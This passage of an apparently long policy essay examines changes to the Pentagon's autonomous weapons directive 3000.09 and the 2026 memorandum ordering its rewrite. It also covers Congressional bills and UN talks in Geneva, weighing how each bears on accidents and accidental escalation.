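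The 2023 directive no longer uses the phrase "loss of control of the system". In most places the phrase was deleted, and in a few it was replaced with a reference to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording covers more hostile acts, since an enemy can interfere with a drone without taking it over. But it leaves out a weapon that its own crew can't stop, which the old phrase could cover. Other provisions partly fill the gap, including the rule that a weapon must end an engagement it can't finish as intended. The official who briefed campaigners said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

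Under the 2012 directive, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons work as expected. In the 2023 version, they will "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre calls the new wording softer, and Human Rights Watch calls it weaker. It is also more accurate, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work as expected, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient". The section on testing still aims "to ensure" that systems function as anticipated, so the drafters either overlooked that wording or didn't see much difference.

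The department also dropped a 2012 rule that required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure a weapon would not start choosing new targets if it lost its communications link. The new exemption from review preserves much of this protection, because it covers only semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended" to be autonomous. A drone meant to choose targets on its own when jammed has such a mode and needs review. But the new wording depends on what designers intended and no longer makes them plan for a lost link. The explicit rule seems worth having because jamming is so common in modern war.

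The exemptions for defensive weapons now also cover weapons that defend a base without being located there, and networked weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles. Scharre notes that people on the spot could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) concludes that an exempt weapon may keep firing when the network fails and no supervisor is on site. The directive doesn't quite grant that permission, since an exempt weapon must be designed so that its operator can stop it, but it doesn't require the weapon to cease fire when the link drops.

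The other new exemption, for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, matters more for accidental war. It doesn't require the weapon to be responding to a fast or massed attack. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense. He imagined a robot dog carrying supplies and armed with an autonomous cannon for self-defense. It wanders near enemy tanks and starts fighting. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

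The same exemption could cover an uncrewed boat with a self-defense gun, patrolling near a rival's fleet. In 2016, Scharre worried about a similar case, in which a machine is on patrol during a crisis before anyone has decided to fight. The boat seems more likely to start a war than the imagined Army drone, yet it might not need either of the two rounds of senior approval that the drone does.

### Waivers for urgent need

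The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 directive used "and" to join the three officials who could request a waiver. The 2023 version uses "or", so in theory any one of the reviewers can request a waiver without the others' agreement. Scharre describes the waiver clause as a way to escape the approval process entirely.

The old waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The new waiver has no such exception and covers every requirement in the section on senior review, including the two legal checks. But paragraph 2.9.c still requires the services to ensure that lawyers review these weapons, and the waiver doesn't apply to that paragraph or to the section on testing. A drone needed urgently could therefore skip the senior officials' approval but would still need legal review and testing. Keeping the old exception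 would have been clearer.

In December 2025, President Trump signed a law requiring the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of each waiver (PolicyRisk, *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*). Each notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex.

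### Judgment, control and secrecy

Human Rights Watch objects most broadly to the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the 2023 directive keeps from the 2012 version. The group wants "meaningful human control", with bans on weapons that lack it and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither kind of weapon, and no one has defined which level of judgment is appropriate or said who decides.

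Horowitz answers that meaningful human control implies more supervision than even today's guided missiles receive. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile can't always call it back, but nobody regards that missile as outside human control. A person authorizes the use of force and is accountable for it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise reads the standard as requiring someone to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

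He is persuasive about missiles. But in his examples of future autonomous missiles and aircraft, a commander has already authorized force, and in one the aircraft are in "an active war zone". The hard case for accidental war is a patrol in a tense peace, where a commander launches a drone hoping it won't fire. The decision to launch might meet the standard, but the drone might not encounter anything until hours later, when the situation may have changed.

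The two sides mostly agree on the facts about whether the new procedure restrains anyone. Horowitz describes the review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". Scharre points out that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thinks the clearer procedure gives program managers permission to go ahead, and Mary Wareham, a longtime campaigner against autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that it is "not a policy of self-restraint". A procedure that people can follow is still better than one they avoid because they don't understand it, even if it also allows more weapons to pass review.

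The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the update, officials disclosed less. In January 2023 one told campaigners that he couldn't comment on individual systems. That August, a senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but said the details were classified (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). The department has an obvious reason not to name particular weapons, but an enemy would learn very little from a yearly count of reviews and waivers, and the department in effect gave a count of zero in 2019.

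Congress now requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated March 26, 2026) describes these reporting duties but does not give the number of reviews or waivers. It also notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the military had authorized offensive, fully autonomous weapons for deployment, and of no official statement denying that it had.

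## 2023 to December 2026: an order to rewrite the directive and a new mandate in Geneva

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. No new version was public by December 5, 2026, so the 2023 text, with its definitions, exemptions and waiver, remains the latest available. Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review in the 2023 text as the current one.

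The Pentagon could have finished an update without publishing it. If so, some members of Congress probably know, because a fiscal 2024 law requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

### What the memorandum asks for

The order takes up one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. The yearly reviews are supposed to "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies both to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously and make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials could cite the first requirement to argue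 for cutting the senior review or the second to argue for keeping it.

The memorandum's stated reasons are that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and let the military become dependent on single vendors, while rivals fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It doesn't mention unintended engagements or escalation. Its closest reference is a definition of "AI incident response", which covers recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but the public text never uses the term again.

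The complaint about vendors follows a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association. The memorandum now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. This is a reasonable precaution, since an enemy might find and use the same means of disabling the system. It also leaves a supplier with doubts about a weapon little power to act on them once the military has it.

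Outside groups disagreed about the memorandum. EPIC, a privacy organization, said it removed guardrails on AI (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026), while Rocco welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

### Accidents that an enemy wants

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. After such an accident, a host country might close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego worried that adversaries would exploit this by manipulating hastily fielded Pentagon weapons to cause accidents.

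The directive already counts spoofing, hacking and decoys as causes of failure, but Gallego's point makes a low error rate less reassuring. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 10,000 encounters. If those encounters come up by chance, the error will probably never occur in a small deployment. But an enemy who wants the error will search for the situation that produces it, then recreate it next to an allied convoy.

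Gallego was thinking of alliances, but the same trick could start a war. Someone who wanted the United States and another country to fight could deliberately cause an American drone to fire on that country's patrol boat. The American government would then have to persuade the other government that a third party had caused the attack, possibly without being sure of this itself.

He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26, including whether the department had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. In an interview for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Gallego also argued that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war", a concern that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

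A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Neither version of the directive requires a human in the loop. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

### The case for speed

Hegseth had argued for faster fielding in a January memo on AI strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote. "Speed wins," he wrote, and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has a point, because a review that delays a better weapon by a year can also lead to deaths, and no board of inquiry will count them.

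Ukraine is the usual example, because its forces can adapt drones, software and tactics within days. Wood and Hamilton think time pressure is greatest on the review under Directive 3000.09. A review that begins only when a weapon is ready also wastes work, because developers may already have built several newer versions on top of any defect it finds. Wood and Hamilton still oppose cutting the review, and note that many rules that look pointless were written after accidents, some of them deadly.

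Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months. That is a decent argument for yearly reviews, though not necessarily for the 90-day deadline. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a new version of the directive because he still trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

The argument for faster approval seems much stronger during a war, when troops suffer from every month of delay. In a tense peace, delay does less harm, and a mistaken shot could do far more than it would during a war. An update could therefore speed up approval for weapons that units use in active fighting and keep the slower process for weapons on peacetime patrol. Because the same drone can do both jobs, the limit would have to apply to its missions as well as its design.

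The rewrite could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is now a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should cover it. Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions instead. A strike early in the 2026 war with Iran supports the broader approach. American forces hit a girls' school that their records labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data was old. If nobody meant to attack a school, this looks like an unintended engagement, but the fault was in the target data, and a review of the missile would not have found it.

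Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' drone programs under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command's first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single headquarters could spread the lessons of an accident quickly, but it could also put the same software, with the same hidden faults, into far more weapons.

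### What Congress might require

Congress could settle part of this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10. The draft would write the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association, so the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting the directive. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

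The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon would need records of how it chose its targets and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. These requirements would restore some of what the directive lost when the 2023 revision removed the phrase "loss of control of the system". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

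The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be the most useful provision for preventing accidents. A record of near misses across every unit would provide some of the data on rare errors that trials can't, and reveal problems before anyone died. It would work only if crews reported honestly, and they are less likely to do so if they expect punishment.

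One provision, which deals directly with escalation, would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

The House draft is less demanding. It would give the Pentagon a year after the bill becomes law to update its policy, and would require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping an autonomous weapon's use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the review in an emergency.

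Both drafts became tied to other disputes. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July over the war in Iran. A week later, the House passed its version 216 to 212, under a rule that attached it to a disputed voting bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On October 26, Price (2026) wrote in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was considering safeguards. In its November 30 memo, the Pentagon still planned for the possibility that Congress would not pass the legislation the new command needs, which suggests the defense bill had not become law by then.

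### Testing and law in Geneva

In Geneva in 2023, the United States promoted rules much like its own. With Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it offered the GGE draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians or to cause excessive civilian harm. The laws of war already forbid such attacks. Other articles covered precautions such as testing, training and legal review. The draft therefore treated accidents as partly an engineering problem and partly a legal one, and did not address escalation.

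That May, the group agreed on a report advising states, where necessary, to limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The 2019 report did not include the limits on duration and area. Delegates adopted these limits to protect civilians, but the same limits would also restrain Scharre's runaway drone.

The United States separately launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed its voluntary commitments, but Russia and China have not. To prevent accidents, the declaration relies mostly on testing, along with safeguards that let operators disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons.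 The version that governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted this provision, which was the clearest on escalation.

The UN General Assembly has been more willing to discuss war between states. In December 2023 it adopted a resolution, led by Austria, that expressed concern about an arms race and about autonomous weapons "lowering the threshold for conflict". The vote was 152 to 4. The United States voted in favor, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Resolutions in 2024 added miscalculation and escalation to these concerns. But the concerns appear in the preambles, where the Assembly explains its worries. In the operative paragraphs, it mainly asks for reports and meetings. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, which more than 150 states supported.

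### Who wants what

Russia holds that existing humanitarian law is enough. It opposes a new binding agreement and objects to moving the talks out of the CCW, where it has a veto. The United States has also preferred voluntary commitments to a treaty, though it has been more willing than Russia to write detailed commitments.

China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on weapons that carry out their whole task without human involvement, cannot be stopped once started and can evolve by learning on their own. Hardly any military would want to buy such a weapon. The ban would permit Patriot, the Harpy and the patrol drones that worry Scharre, since their operators can usually stop them or they stop on their own.

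Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan are among more than 100 states that want a treaty. Many of them favor a plan promoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users can't sufficiently predict, and regulate the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons is an attempt to prevent accidents by law, but someone would still have to test weapons to determine which are unpredictable. Pakistan, which has a disputed border with a nuclear rival, has been among the most persistent in raising concerns about escalation.

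The "rolling text", a draft that the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on, drew on these positions. The drafts of 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining Washington's preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners' "control". They repeated the limits on targets, time and area, and asked for testing, training and legal reviews. Their purpose was compliance with humanitarian law, so they treated accidents chiefly as a danger to civilians. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text good enough to start negotiations.

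The CCW's members held their Review Conference, which takes place about every five years, from November 16 to 21, 2026. In its final document, they directed experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This is progress from the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements of an instrument". But the members did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, so Austria can still work toward a binding protocol while Russia holds out for something voluntary. Under the consensus rule, any member can prevent an agreement.

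If the talks fail, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Even without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons might protect many civilians by stigmatizing the weapons. It would do less to prevent accidental war, because the most dangerous accidents would involve the countries most likely to stay out.

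### A channel for after the accident

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

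The channel could help in the hours after a drone fired at the wrong ship, when the other government has to decide whether the shot was an attack, though it would do nothing to prevent the shot. An American official could explain that the drone had malfunctioned, order the others home and offer to share what investigators find. The Chinese side would have reason to doubt the explanation, since a country that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing. Visible steps such as grounding the fleet would be more convincing than the call. Horowitz's proposed incidents agreement would help more, because the two militaries would already have discussed their systems.

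Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused the call.
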